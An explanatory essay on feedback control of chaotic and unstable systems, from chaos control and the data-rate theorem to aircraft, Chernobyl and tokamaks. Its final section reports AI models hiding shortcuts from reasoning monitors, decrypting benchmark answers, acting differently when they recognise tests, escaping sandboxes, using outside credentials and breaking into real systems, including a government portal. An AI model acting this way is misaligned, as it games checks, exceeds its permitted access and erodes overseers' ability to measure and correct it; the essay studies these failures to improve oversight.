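A single disturbance of 0.02 would push x outside the range where the controller acts. The controller would then switch off, and the map would behave chaotically until x happened to return to that range. Ott and colleagues saw such chaotic bursts when they simulated 1,500 steps of a two-variable map with noise. The bursts were rarer when the noise was weaker. They regard the method as effective if the system spends most of its time near the orbit, even if it sometimes leaves.

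The estimates behind the correction can be quite rough. If the controller multiplies the deviation by some number k instead of 9.97, each step multiplies the deviation by

−1.9 + 0.191·k

The deviation shrinks as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1, which is true for any k between about 4.7 and 15.2. So the controller still works, though more slowly, if k is 50% too high or too low. Forecasting the same map far ahead tolerates much less error. The controller does need the right sign, because a negative k would push x away from the target.

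### Feedback without a model

In 1992 the physicist Kestutis Pyragas found a way to do without most of these estimates. In *Continuous control of chaos by self-controlling feedback*, Pyragas has the controller compare the system's output with its output one cycle earlier and push in proportion to the difference:

F(t) = K·[y(t − τ) − y(t)]

Here y is the measured output, K is the strength of the push, and the delay τ is the length of the desired cycle. When the system repeats itself exactly, the current and delayed outputs are equal and the push is zero, so the controller stabilizes the orbit without changing it. The controller needs no equations and no computer, since an electronic delay line can supply the earlier output. The operator finds τ and K by trial and knows they are right when the push almost disappears.

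Pyragas also works an example on the logistic map, this time at r = 4, where the fixed point is 0.75 and the slope is −2. He adds K times the difference between the last value and the current one to each new value. If dₙ is the deviation at step n, then for small deviations

dₙ₊₁ = −(2 + K)·dₙ + K·dₙ₋₁

The deviation shrinks to zero if K is between −1 and −0.5. With K = −0.7, it shrinks by about a sixth per step on average, even though the controller does not contain the number 0.75.

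This method cannot hold some orbits. At r = 4 the logistic map has another fixed point at 0, where the slope is +4, so deviations grow without changing sides and no value of K works. Many researchers believed that, in systems that change continuously, delayed feedback can never hold an orbit if deviations grow this way in an odd number of directions. *Refuting the odd number limitation of time-delayed feedback control* shows that this rule is false in general. According to *Geometric invariance of determining and resonating centers* (2021), it does hold for systems driven by an outside rhythm. For other systems it was only a conjecture in a footnote, which later writers often cited as proven.

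Even where delayed feedback is possible, it works poorly on very unstable orbits, as Illing, Gauthier and Blakely (2006) explain in *Controlling fast chaos in opto-electronic delay dynamical systems*. A later version of the method compares the output with a weighted average over many earlier cycles, which lets it stabilize some orbits that the original can't.

### A ribbon, a laser and a heart

In 1990, William Ditto's group carried out the first experiment with the method of Ott and colleagues. They clamped a strip of magnetic material, ten centimetres long and 0.025 millimetres thick, at its lower end. The strip's stiffness depends on the magnetic field around it, and a field that oscillated about once a second made it sway chaotically. A sensor measured the position of one point near the base once per oscillation. The group used 2,350 of these measurements to find an orbit on which the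 point was in the same position at each measurement. They then kept the strip on that orbit by adjusting the constant part of the field.

Boccaletti and colleagues report that control lasted more than 200,000 oscillations, or about 64 hours, with corrections of at most 9 per cent. They also held the ribbon on an orbit that repeated every two oscillations. If deviations grew by a factor of 1.9 per oscillation, as in the logistic example, an open-loop plan for 200,000 oscillations would have required knowing the starting position to about 56,000 decimal places. Even then, a tiny vibration of the table would have ruined the plan.

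Rajarshi Roy's group had more mixed results with a laser in 1992. A crystal inside the laser turned some of its infrared light green and made the brightness fluctuate chaotically. At regular intervals, the controller compared the brightness with a reference level and briefly changed the current powering the laser in proportion to the difference. When the laser produced little green light, the chaos was weak, and changes of a few per cent in the current held the brightness in repeating patterns, including one that repeated every nine pulses.

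When the laser produced a lot of green light, the chaos was too strong for this. The group could still keep the brightness steady by setting the reference level to the average brightness and matching the interval between corrections to the laser's natural oscillations. But if they changed the power, they lost control and had to readjust the controller. Later researchers partly solved this by following an orbit as the power changed. They kept a laser steady up to three times the power at which it starts to work, but only for its infrared light.

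The best evidence that measurement matters comes from heart tissue. In *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (1992), Garfinkel and colleagues kept alive pieces of the wall between the lower chambers of rabbits' hearts and gave them a toxic dose of ouabain, a heart drug. About 85 per cent of the samples eventually beat with no repeating pattern. The team knew of no setting that would affect the whole tissue quickly enough, so they changed the timing of the beats directly, which is like nudging the ball in the saddle comparison. A computer recorded the times between beats for 5 to 60 seconds and estimated where the unstable orbit was. When the rhythm next came near the orbit, the computer used an electrical pulse to trigger a beat slightly early.

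The team gained control in 8 of 11 runs, and the chaos returned whenever they switched the controller off. On average, the computer triggered no more than one beat in three. The team also tried evenly spaced pulses at nearly the same average rate, but these never produced a regular rhythm and often made the beating more irregular. The success therefore depended on timing the pulses according to what the heart had just done.

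The team wanted an orbit with equal intervals between beats, but got patterns that repeated after two or more beats, usually three. The corrections were often too inaccurate to keep the rhythm close to the orbit on every beat. The computer could also only bring beats forward, not delay them. In two runs the control still slowed the average heart rate, because a very short interval tended to follow a very long one, so preventing the long intervals removed many of the short ones.

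This is far from a treatment for patients. Garfinkel and colleagues say that the relevance of their drug-induced arrhythmia to human ones has not been established. In fibrillation, the most dangerous kind of irregular beating, the disorder also varies from place to place in the heart. Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart* explains that controlling this kind of chaos requires acting at many sites. An ordinary defibrillator avoids the problem by giving the whole heart one shock of about 1,000 volts. The institute's researchers found that natural irregularities in heart tissue can serve as these sites, so much weaker pulses may be enough. Weiss and colleagues point out that a doctor would still need a way to end the arrhythmia after making it regular.

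### Small pushes with large effects

Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be an advantage to a controller. If a system has settled into a stable cycle, a small change to its settings will alter that cycle only slightly, but small corrections can hold a chaotic system on any of a large number of different orbits. An engineer could therefore use one machine for several purposes by switching between its orbits.

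Sensitivity can also shorten the wait. At r = 4, the logistic map's doubling makes a change of one millionth grow to about the size of the whole range in 20 steps. A controller that knows the state and the rule precisely enough can choose a tiny change that will grow and bring the system close to the target. Researchers call this targeting. Boccaletti and colleagues say it can reduce the wait by orders of magnitude. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reports the first experiment in which it worked.

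But errors grow as fast as intended changes. A push of one millionth is useless if the controller knows the state only to one thousandth. Targeting therefore needs better forecasts than holding an orbit does, and the controller may have to measure and correct again along the way.

NASA relied on the same sensitivity to send its ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet. Since 1978 the spacecraft had been studying the solar wind near a point between the Earth and the Sun where it could keep pace with the Earth. Orbits around that point are unstable, so a small push can move a spacecraft out of them. In 1982 flight controllers used short engine burns to put ISEE-3 on a new route, which took it past the Moon five times. The Moon's gravity changed its course far more than the burns did. In September 1985 it flew through the tail of the comet Giacobini–Zinner and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

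The flight controllers did need forecasts, some months long. They could make these because errors in a spacecraft's path grow slowly compared with the time it takes to track the craft and fire its engine again. They also didn't have to get the whole route right in advance, since they could correct it before each pass of the Moon.

### Steering irreducible systems

Irreducibility need not prevent feedback control either, because a controller that works one step at a time has little need for a shortcut to a distant step. Rule 30, which Wolfram suspects is irreducible, is an example. It computes a cell's next value as p + q + r + qr (modulo 2), where p is the cell's left-hand neighbor. Since p appears in no other term, flipping it always flips the result, so a controller can set the cell's next value by choosing p.

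Suppose a controller must keep one column white. Before each step, it reads the three cells above the next cell in that column and applies the rule to them once. If the result would be black, it flips the left-hand cell. The column then stays white for as long as the controller runs, whatever the starting row. By Condrey's theorem, the rule alone could not keep the column white for ever if the starting row had a finite, nonzero number of black cells. The controller could make the column spell out a message in binary in the same way.

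The controller takes a step for every step of the automaton, so it provides no shortcut, and it controls only one column. Each flip also alters cells elsewhere, and the controller has no information about the resulting pattern. It also needs access to a suitable cell. Under rule 110, flipping the left-hand cell changes the result only when the other two cells are both black, so a controller that could flip only that cell would often be unable to change the result.

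In physical systems, people usually want to control something coarser than a single cell. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room whose air is turbulent, and it can ignore the individual eddies because of a simple balance:

rate of change of heat in the room = heat from the boiler − heat lost

Eddies carry heat from one part of the room to another, but they hardly change the total. The total heat is therefore a pocket of reducibility, and it responds simply to the boiler even when the air moves in complicated ways. Ordinary feedback on temperature can be very precise. Illing and colleagues used a commercial controller to keep the temperature of a laser's mount stable to a thousandth of a degree, while the rest of their apparatus was designed to produce chaos.

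Boccaletti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singer and Bau filled an upright ring with fluid, heated its lower half and cooled its upper half. The flow behaves much like Lorenz's simulated fluid, with oscillations that grow before each reversal. A controller suppressed these chaotic oscillations by measuring the temperature difference between the left and right sides of the ring and adjusting the heater in proportion. It did not track the fluid at every point around the ring.

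A single measurement can sometimes be enough to control a chaotic system, even one with a great many variables. *Controlling Chaos in High Dimensional Systems* (1992) describes a feedback method that models only one or a few of the variables and doesn't require the system's equations. But in 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered the control of patterns spread over space an open question, and the control of turbulent flows a hope for the future.

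Controlling a coarse variable also leaves the finer ones free to vary. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees while a cold draught blows on the person by the window. To stop the draught, someone has to measure the air by the window and be able to change it there.

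## Calculating the information and speed that feedback needs

A controller can hold a chaotic system steady without a long forecast, but only if measurements keep arriving and corrections take effect in time. The faster errors grow, the more information the controller needs and the less time it has to act. Engineers can calculate both limits from that growth rate.

### The data-rate theorem

In the simplest example, a single number x should stay near zero. At each step the system multiplies x by a, and the controller adds a correction u:

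x → a·x + u

Suppose a is 2 and the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L. One step later that interval is 2L long. The correction can move the interval but cannot shorten it, because the controller adds the same u wherever in the interval x happens to be. Only new information shortens it. If a sensor sends one of N possible messages, each message picks out part of the interval, and the longest part is at least 1/N of the whole. In the worst case, the uncertainty therefore changes by a factor of at least a/N per step. To shrink it, N must be greater than a. A message with N possible values carries log₂N bits, so the required data rate R is

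R > log₂a bits per step

If errors double at each step, the controller must receive more than one bit per step. This is the data-rate theorem for a system with one variable. *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* (Nair, Evans and colleagues, 2004) points out that several groups had reached the same minimum rate from different assumptions, and that it depended only on how fast the system's errors grow. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a more general version of the theorem, and Nair and Evans with one for noisy systems.

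An open-loop plan for 400 steps needs about as much information as a feedback controller does, but it needs all 400 bits before the first step. The feedback controller can collect them from 400 crude measurements as it runs.

Real systems also suffer new disturbances. Suppose a random push of up to 0.01 in either direction shifts x after each correction. The controller always aims for the middle of the interval, so the interval's length changes as follows:

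L → (2/N)·L + 0.02

| Possible messages | Bits per step | How close to zero x is certain to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No fixed limit |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.011 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.010 |

There is no limit with one bit, but adding a second sets a limit of 0.02, and adding six more only halves it. No sensor could bring the limit below 0.01, because each push comes after that step's correction.

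The requirement hardly changes if pushes have no maximum size, as long as large ones are rare enough. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) shows that the number of possible messages still only has to exceed the growth factor, so three messages are enough when errors double.

### Several variables and nonlinear systems

In a system with several variables, errors may grow in some directions and shrink in others. The growth factor in each direction is the size of an eigenvalue λᵢ of the matrix that describes one step. The controller needs

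R > Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step

where the sum includes only the eigenvalues of size 1 or more. If errors triple in one direction, grow by half in a second and halve in a third, the minimum is log₂3 + log₂1.5, or about 2.2 bits. The third direction costs nothing because its errors die out by themselves. A system with a thousand variables may therefore need very little information to control, if errors grow in only one or two directions.

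The classical theorem assumes that the state is measured perfectly and that information is lost only on the way to the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same minimum applies to the sensor. It counts only the information that each new observation adds about the directions in which errors grow. A camera's millions of bits per second do not help if none of them concern the growing error. If the sensor falls below the minimum, no controller can make up for it. Exceeding the minimum is not always enough, because a blurred or distorted measurement can leave an awkwardly shaped uncertainty. The paper adds a term to cover that case.

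For nonlinear systems, the growth factor varies from place to place, so Nair and colleagues define the required rate differently. They take a region where the state should stay and cover it with small pieces, each of which must have a sequence of corrections that brings every state in it back inside the region. The number of starting states that the controller must distinguish to choose the right corrections grows over time. The topological feedback entropy is the slowest possible rate of that growth, in bits per step. Nair and colleagues proved that a controller can keep the state in the region if its data rate exceeds this entropy, but not if the rate is lower.

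The paper's example is the tent map, a chaotic rule that doubles small differences at each step. Without control, it generates one bit of information per step. Its feedback entropy on the interval from 0 to 1 is still zero, because x stays in that interval without control. To hold x at the map's fixed point of 2/3, the controller needs more than one bit per step, by the eigenvalue formula. By the same formula, holding the logistic map at its fixed point when r = 3.9 takes more than log₂1.9, or about 0.93, bits per step.

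The information needed therefore depends on what the operator wants as well as on the system. A controller may need no information to keep a chaotic system within wide limits, but it needs a steady supply to keep the system on one exact path. The formula for a fixed point applies only near that point, so a controller with enough information to hold the state there may not have enough to bring it back from far away.

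### What a delay costs

Suppose deviations double every second and the loop delay is 10 seconds. Each deviation then grows 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold before its correction takes effect. If the strongest correction can cancel a deviation of 1, the controller must catch the deviation while it is still below about 0.001. In general,

largest deviation to catch = largest deviation to cancel / 2^(delay / doubling time)

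| Loop delay | Growth before correction | Must catch a deviation below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 seconds | 32 | 0.03 |
| 10 seconds | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 20 seconds | about 1 million | 0.000001 |

This is the formula for the prediction horizon in another form. If the initial error is the smallest deviation the sensor can detect, and the tolerance is the largest deviation the controller can cancel, the prediction horizon must be longer than the loop delay.

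Even with a perfect sensor, a sudden disturbance of 0.002 will grow to about 2 before any correction for it can take effect, which is more than the controller can cancel. The only remedies are a faster loop, a stronger correction or protection from disturbances of that size.

The controller also has to forecast over its own delay. If it measures a deviation of 0.0005, it must prepare a correction for a deviation of about 0.5, the size it will reach ten seconds later. It must also allow for earlier corrections that have not yet taken effect. People fail to do this when they keep turning up a slow shower because the water is still cold, and then scald themselves.

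Errors in this forecast matter more when the delay is long. Suppose the controller's designers think that deviations double every 1.1 seconds, when they double every second. With a delay of one second, the correction will be about 6 per cent too small, which the next correction can repair. With a delay of ten seconds, the designers will expect growth by a factor of 545 instead of 1,024, so the correction will remove only about half of the deviation and the rest will keep doubling.

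### Unstable aircraft

In December 1989, the control engineer Gunter Stein gave a lecture about machines that are dangerous because their deviations grow quickly. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, illustrates the difficulty with a stick balanced on one's hand. If the stick's weight is at the top, a small tilt grows as e^(pt), where

p = √(g / L)

g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. A stick of 10 feet (3 metres) has a p of about 1.8 per second, so its tilt doubles every 0.4 seconds. The tilt of a one-foot stick doubles every 0.12 seconds, which is too fast for most people.

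Stein compares p with the loop's available bandwidth Ω, the highest frequency at which engineers can rely on the equipment to respond as designed. He then applies a law that Hendrik Bode discovered. At each frequency, the sensitivity S is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. S below 1 means that feedback helps at that frequency, and S above 1 means that it makes things worse. For a system with one growing direction, the logarithm of S, added up over all frequencies, is always π·p. Stein calls this quantity "dirt", because a designer can shovel it from one frequency to another but never get rid of it. Nearly all of it has to fit below Ω, so at some frequency S must be at least about

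e^(πp/Ω)

Stein puts a person's bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, someone balancing a three-foot stick must amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 2.4. With a six-inch stick, the minimum factor is about 8, so even a small mistake can bring the stick down.

The X-29, an American research aircraft with wings that swept forward, was unstable by design because this improved its performance at supersonic speeds. At some lower speeds, p was as high as 6 per second, like that of a one-foot stick. At that rate, a deviation would have grown about 400-fold in a second if the controller had stopped. The bandwidth was limited to about 40 radians per second because the fuselage bent at higher frequencies and the computers read the sensors only 80 times a second.

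From these figures, Stein calculated that any controller with good control at low frequencies would amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. Several teams had already tried and failed to design a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. It completed 374 test flights without an accident, so a feedback loop close to its limit can still work, but with little margin for error. Stein recommends a bandwidth at least ten times p, and the X-29's was less than seven times p.

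Such a controller must also never stop working. Stein estimates that even the best electronic equipment fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so the X-29 carried three digital control channels and three simpler analogue ones. Majority voting among identical channels protects against a broken part, but not against a design error they all share.

The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen was only about half as unstable as the X-29, but a prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 even though its hardware had not failed. An aircraft's control surfaces can move only so fast, so a large correction takes longer than a small one. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, the aircraft recovered from small commands, but a slightly larger one made it diverge. Engineers redesigned the Gripen's controller, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign solved the problem. Tests with small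 disturbances may therefore be a poor guide to how a system handles large ones.

### The Chernobyl reactor

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was unstable only at low power. More steam in its tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. At its normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat, other effects outweighed this feedback. The operating rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts, but nothing in the equipment prevented it.

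During preparations for a test, the operators let the power fall to 30 megawatts, then raised it to 200 by pulling out control rods, which slow the reaction when inserted. This left only six to eight rods in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30. The operators also switched off some of the automatic shutdown circuits. When the test began, steam increased. The controller inserted all the available rods as fast as they could move, but they were too few and too slow. Stein gives an estimated peak of 300,000 megawatts, nearly a hundred times the normal output.

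Stein uses the final rise in power to estimate p at 1.5 to 2 per second. Short (2016), in the MIT lecture *Chernobyl*, describes a 600-fold increase in four seconds, which works out at 1.6 per second. A 10-foot stick falls about this fast, and a person can balance a stick of that length. The reactor was uncontrollable because the available corrections were too weak and too slow, not because its power was especially hard to predict.

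Stein calls his account simplified, and it relies on a seminar from the year of the accident. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group published a revised account, INSAG-7, which put more blame on the reactor's design. The control rods took about 18 seconds to go all the way in. They also had graphite sections that at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the reactor, which was the opposite of what the emergency correction was meant to do.

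### Fast feedback with a short forecast

Fusion researchers control a much faster system, the plasma in a tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. A tall, narrow plasma tends to drift up or down faster and faster unless magnetic coils push it back.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, as described in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. According to Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022), the network took in 90 measurements and adjusted the coils to shape the plasma. It updated its commands 10,000 times a second and produced several shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

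The slow computation was done beforehand, in a simulator where the training program could try corrections and score the results. On the real machine, the network only had to turn the latest measurements into coil commands, which kept the loop delay short. The designers still needed a fairly accurate model of the plasma for the simulator, but they did not have to forecast its behavior over a whole experiment.

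Seo and colleagues (2024) added an explicit forecast at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Their neural network estimated the risk of a tearing instability up to 300 milliseconds in advance. In such an instability, the magnetic field lines break and reconnect, and the plasma may escape. When the risk rose, the controller changed the heating or the plasma's shape. These changes take effect more slowly than a change in coil voltage, so the controller needed a longer forecast, though still only a fraction of a second.

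### Must a controller model what it controls?

A controller that needs even a short forecast may seem to need a model as complicated as the system it controls. This idea goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from 1956, sets a limit by counting. Suppose a machine can develop ten different faults and its operator has four remedies. If the same remedy always leaves two different faults with different results, each result can arise at most once per remedy. The ten faults must then lead to at least three different results, and the operator would need ten remedies to get the same result every time. In bits,

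variety of results ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, yet it corrects for many causes of cold. This is consistent with Ashby's law, because an open window and a frosty night need the same response. Applying the law requires counting only the disturbances that need different responses, and a complicated system may have few of those.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a stronger claim. In their set-up, the system is in some state s, the regulator makes some response r, and the two together determine the result. The best regulator is the one whose results vary least, as measured by their entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always makes the same response to the same state, so that

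r = h(s)

for some function h. They call such a regulator a model of the system.

To prove this, suppose that on hot days a greenhouse controller sometimes opens the vents and sometimes leaves them closed, with different results. Making one of the two choices more often would make the results less varied, so this controller is not one of the best. A best controller can therefore choose at random only between responses that lead to the same result, and it would do just as well if it always used the same one of them.

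The theorem establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. It requires the response to depend only on the state, but h could be as crude as "open the vents above 25 degrees", or even the same response to every state. Since the measure of success is consistency, a controller that kept the greenhouse at a constant 60 degrees would count as one of the best. Conant and Ashby note that some of the best regulators are not models, though they call those unnecessarily complex. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations and describes some of the paper's claims as misleading.

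In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2023), the blogger johnswentworth explains that a regulator of this kind behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, but may not do this internally. He argues that the best regulator without superfluous parts must actually build a model if, roughly, it has to summarise its observations before it learns which of many goals it will have to pursue. A controller with one fixed goal can discard any information irrelevant to that goal.

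Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator. They start from a set of acceptable situations and look for a smaller, invariant set, which the regulator and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the states of the surroundings that the invariant set allows and call that list the regulator's "belief". These beliefs always change consistently as new measurements arrive.

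Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open and has only one internal state. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is somewhere acceptable, but that belief never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. The theorem therefore does not determine how much a particular controller has to represent. Pyragas's delayed feedback holds the logistic map at 0.75 without containing that number, which shows that a controller can need to represent very little.

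### No general test for stability

Engineers would like a procedure that could tell, for any system, whether it will stay within bounds. For some quite simple classes of system, no such procedure exists. Consider a state of two numbers, (x, y), and two rules:

Rule A: (x, y) → (2y, 0)

Rule B: (x, y) → (0, 2x)

Either rule alone brings the state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the rules alternate, starting with B, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps growing without limit. So a machine that switches between two modes can be unstable even though each mode is stable by itself.

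This pair is simple enough to check by hand. In *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (2000), Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can tell, for every pair of rules of this kind with any number of variables, whether the state stays bounded whatever the order of switching.

As with the halting problem, engineers can still settle particular cases. They usually look for a single measure of the state's size, similar to energy, that never increases under either rule. For example, if they replace the 2 in both rules with 0.5, x² + y² shrinks at every step, so the state stays bounded in any order of switching. If they cannot find such a measure, the system may still be stable, but the cautious choice is to redesign it until they can.

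### A checklist for a feedback loop

Judging whether a feedback loop can work requires five facts about it. The example in the table is an overloaded website. Users whose requests fail keep retrying, so the queue of unanswered requests doubles every five minutes. The operator can start spare servers, which together can clear a queue of up to 8,000 requests.

| Question | What to work out | The website |
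|---|---|---|
| What does the loop measure? | Whether the measurement shows the deviation that grows, and the smallest deviation that stands out from normal variation | Queue length, which varies by up to 1,500 requests on a normal day |
| How often does it measure? | Whether the information arrives faster than the growing errors require | Every minute; errors require only 0.2 bits a minute |
| How fast do errors grow? | The doubling time, for large deviations as well as small ones | Five minutes |
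| How strong is the correction? | The largest deviation that it can cancel, and whether it pushes in the right direction from the start | 8,000 requests |
| How long does the correction take? | The whole loop delay, including the wait for the next measurement | Up to 1 minute to notice and 14 to start the servers |

The queue doubles three times in 15 minutes, growing eightfold. The operator has to act before it reaches 1,000 requests, but queues of up to 1,500 are normal. The loop therefore fails, even though its sensor supplies far more information than the data-rate theorem requires. More frequent measurements would hardly help, since they could save at most a minute. If the servers started in 9 minutes instead of 14, the queue would only quadruple before they took effect. The operator could then wait until the queue reached 2,000, which is clearly above the normal range.

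## Checking whether an AI system meets the conditions for feedback

Measuring a language model, unlike counting the queue on an overloaded website, can change how the system behaves. This is because developers train the model on what they measure, and because it may recognise a test. In 2026 developers and outside testers published evidence on how well people can measure, correct and stop such systems, much of it after accidents.

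### A sensor that training can spoil

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs that a model is getting a good score without doing the task. For example, an agent might delete failing tests instead of fixing the program.

Google discovered by accident how training can spoil this measurement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The results come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

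| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning from this run would have concluded that shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the solutions showed 26 per cent more signs of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion as those signs, the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

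Training moves the parameters in whichever direction reduces the penalty, and writing less about shortcuts reduces it just as taking fewer does. The penalty made the model write less about shortcuts without making it take fewer, and this did not require a plan to deceive anyone. Physical systems rarely have this problem. The magnetic ribbon that Ditto's group controlled for 64 hours did not learn from the corrections, so the sensor near its base stayed equally accurate throughout.

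This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Developers can therefore protect the measurement by not training against it, and Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The measurement is incomplete even without such training, since 11.2 per cent of the shortcuts went unmentioned from the start. Google noticed the rise because it also examined the solutions. An operator who uses one measurement to correct a model needs at least one other that is not used for the correction.

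### When a model recognises a test

A finished model no longer learns from each correction, but it may still act differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports an early case. The AI company had asked its model to find obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, which made it look better at searching than it was.

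Newer models seem to suspect more often that they are being tested. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced this suspicion more than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also looked for awareness of testing in the model's internal states and scored whether that awareness had shaped an actual choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the same post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

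One small experiment offers an estimate. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the author gave models a task that offered a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with one added line, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.)

| Model | Took the shortcut | Took it when told of the benchmark |
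|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The author did this work in a couple of days, using an unusually obvious temptation, and calls it very tentative. The work doesn't establish why the added line changed the model's behavior. The line may have prompted the model to hide a habit, or reminded it of what people expect, as a speed camera reminds drivers of the limit. In either case, a tester who announced the test would have underestimated the rate in ordinary use by a factor of about five.

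Mistaken beliefs about tests can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection live.

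Measurement can also fail when a system's abilities exceed the range of the test. In June, METR, which tests AI models independently, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, though it based this partly on trends and information from Anthropic.

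Operators of AI systems have some advantages over an engineer controlling a furnace. They can record every word and action, replay an incident on an exact copy and inspect the model's internal states. These advantages are useful only if somebody looks at the records, and in 2026 the feedback loop often failed at this step.

### Correction from one version to the next

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox to see what models do when it has a flaw. In these tests, Mythos 5 used credentials, such as passwords, or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Pogorelec reports that the figure was 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

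Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the earlier model on 9 June, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the later one on 9 November. A measured fault therefore became about twelve times rarer in five months, although nobody could predict either model's output word by word. We would expect this if feedback works across versions.

The two percentages do not show what caused the fall, because five months of development changed much else about the model and there was no version of Mythos 5.2 trained without the correction to compare it with. They also don't measure how often the model misbehaves in everyday use, because the scenarios were designed to tempt it. Correcting the next version also doesn't change copies of the old one that are still running.

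Evaluation awareness is the more serious doubt, because the newer model was also more suspicious that it was being tested. If suspicion hid four in every five cases, roughly the effect peralice found in a different test, the rate without suspicion would be 15.5 per cent, still well below 39 per cent. Awareness would have to hide far more cases than that to explain the whole improvement, but it could easily explain part of it.

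The result also depends on which behaviour testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) distinguishes reaching outside a weakened sandbox from misusing what is there. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures around the model, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to it, reduce how often it reaches outside by up to 96 per cent. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of one third to about 1.3 per cent.

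Corrections of this second kind can take effect much sooner than retraining. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were back in service with a new filter by 1 July, three weeks after their release. Poireault (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the United States had responded with export controls. The filter blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but attackers will look for others.

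### How long it takes to notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached non-public as well as public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign so far that it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

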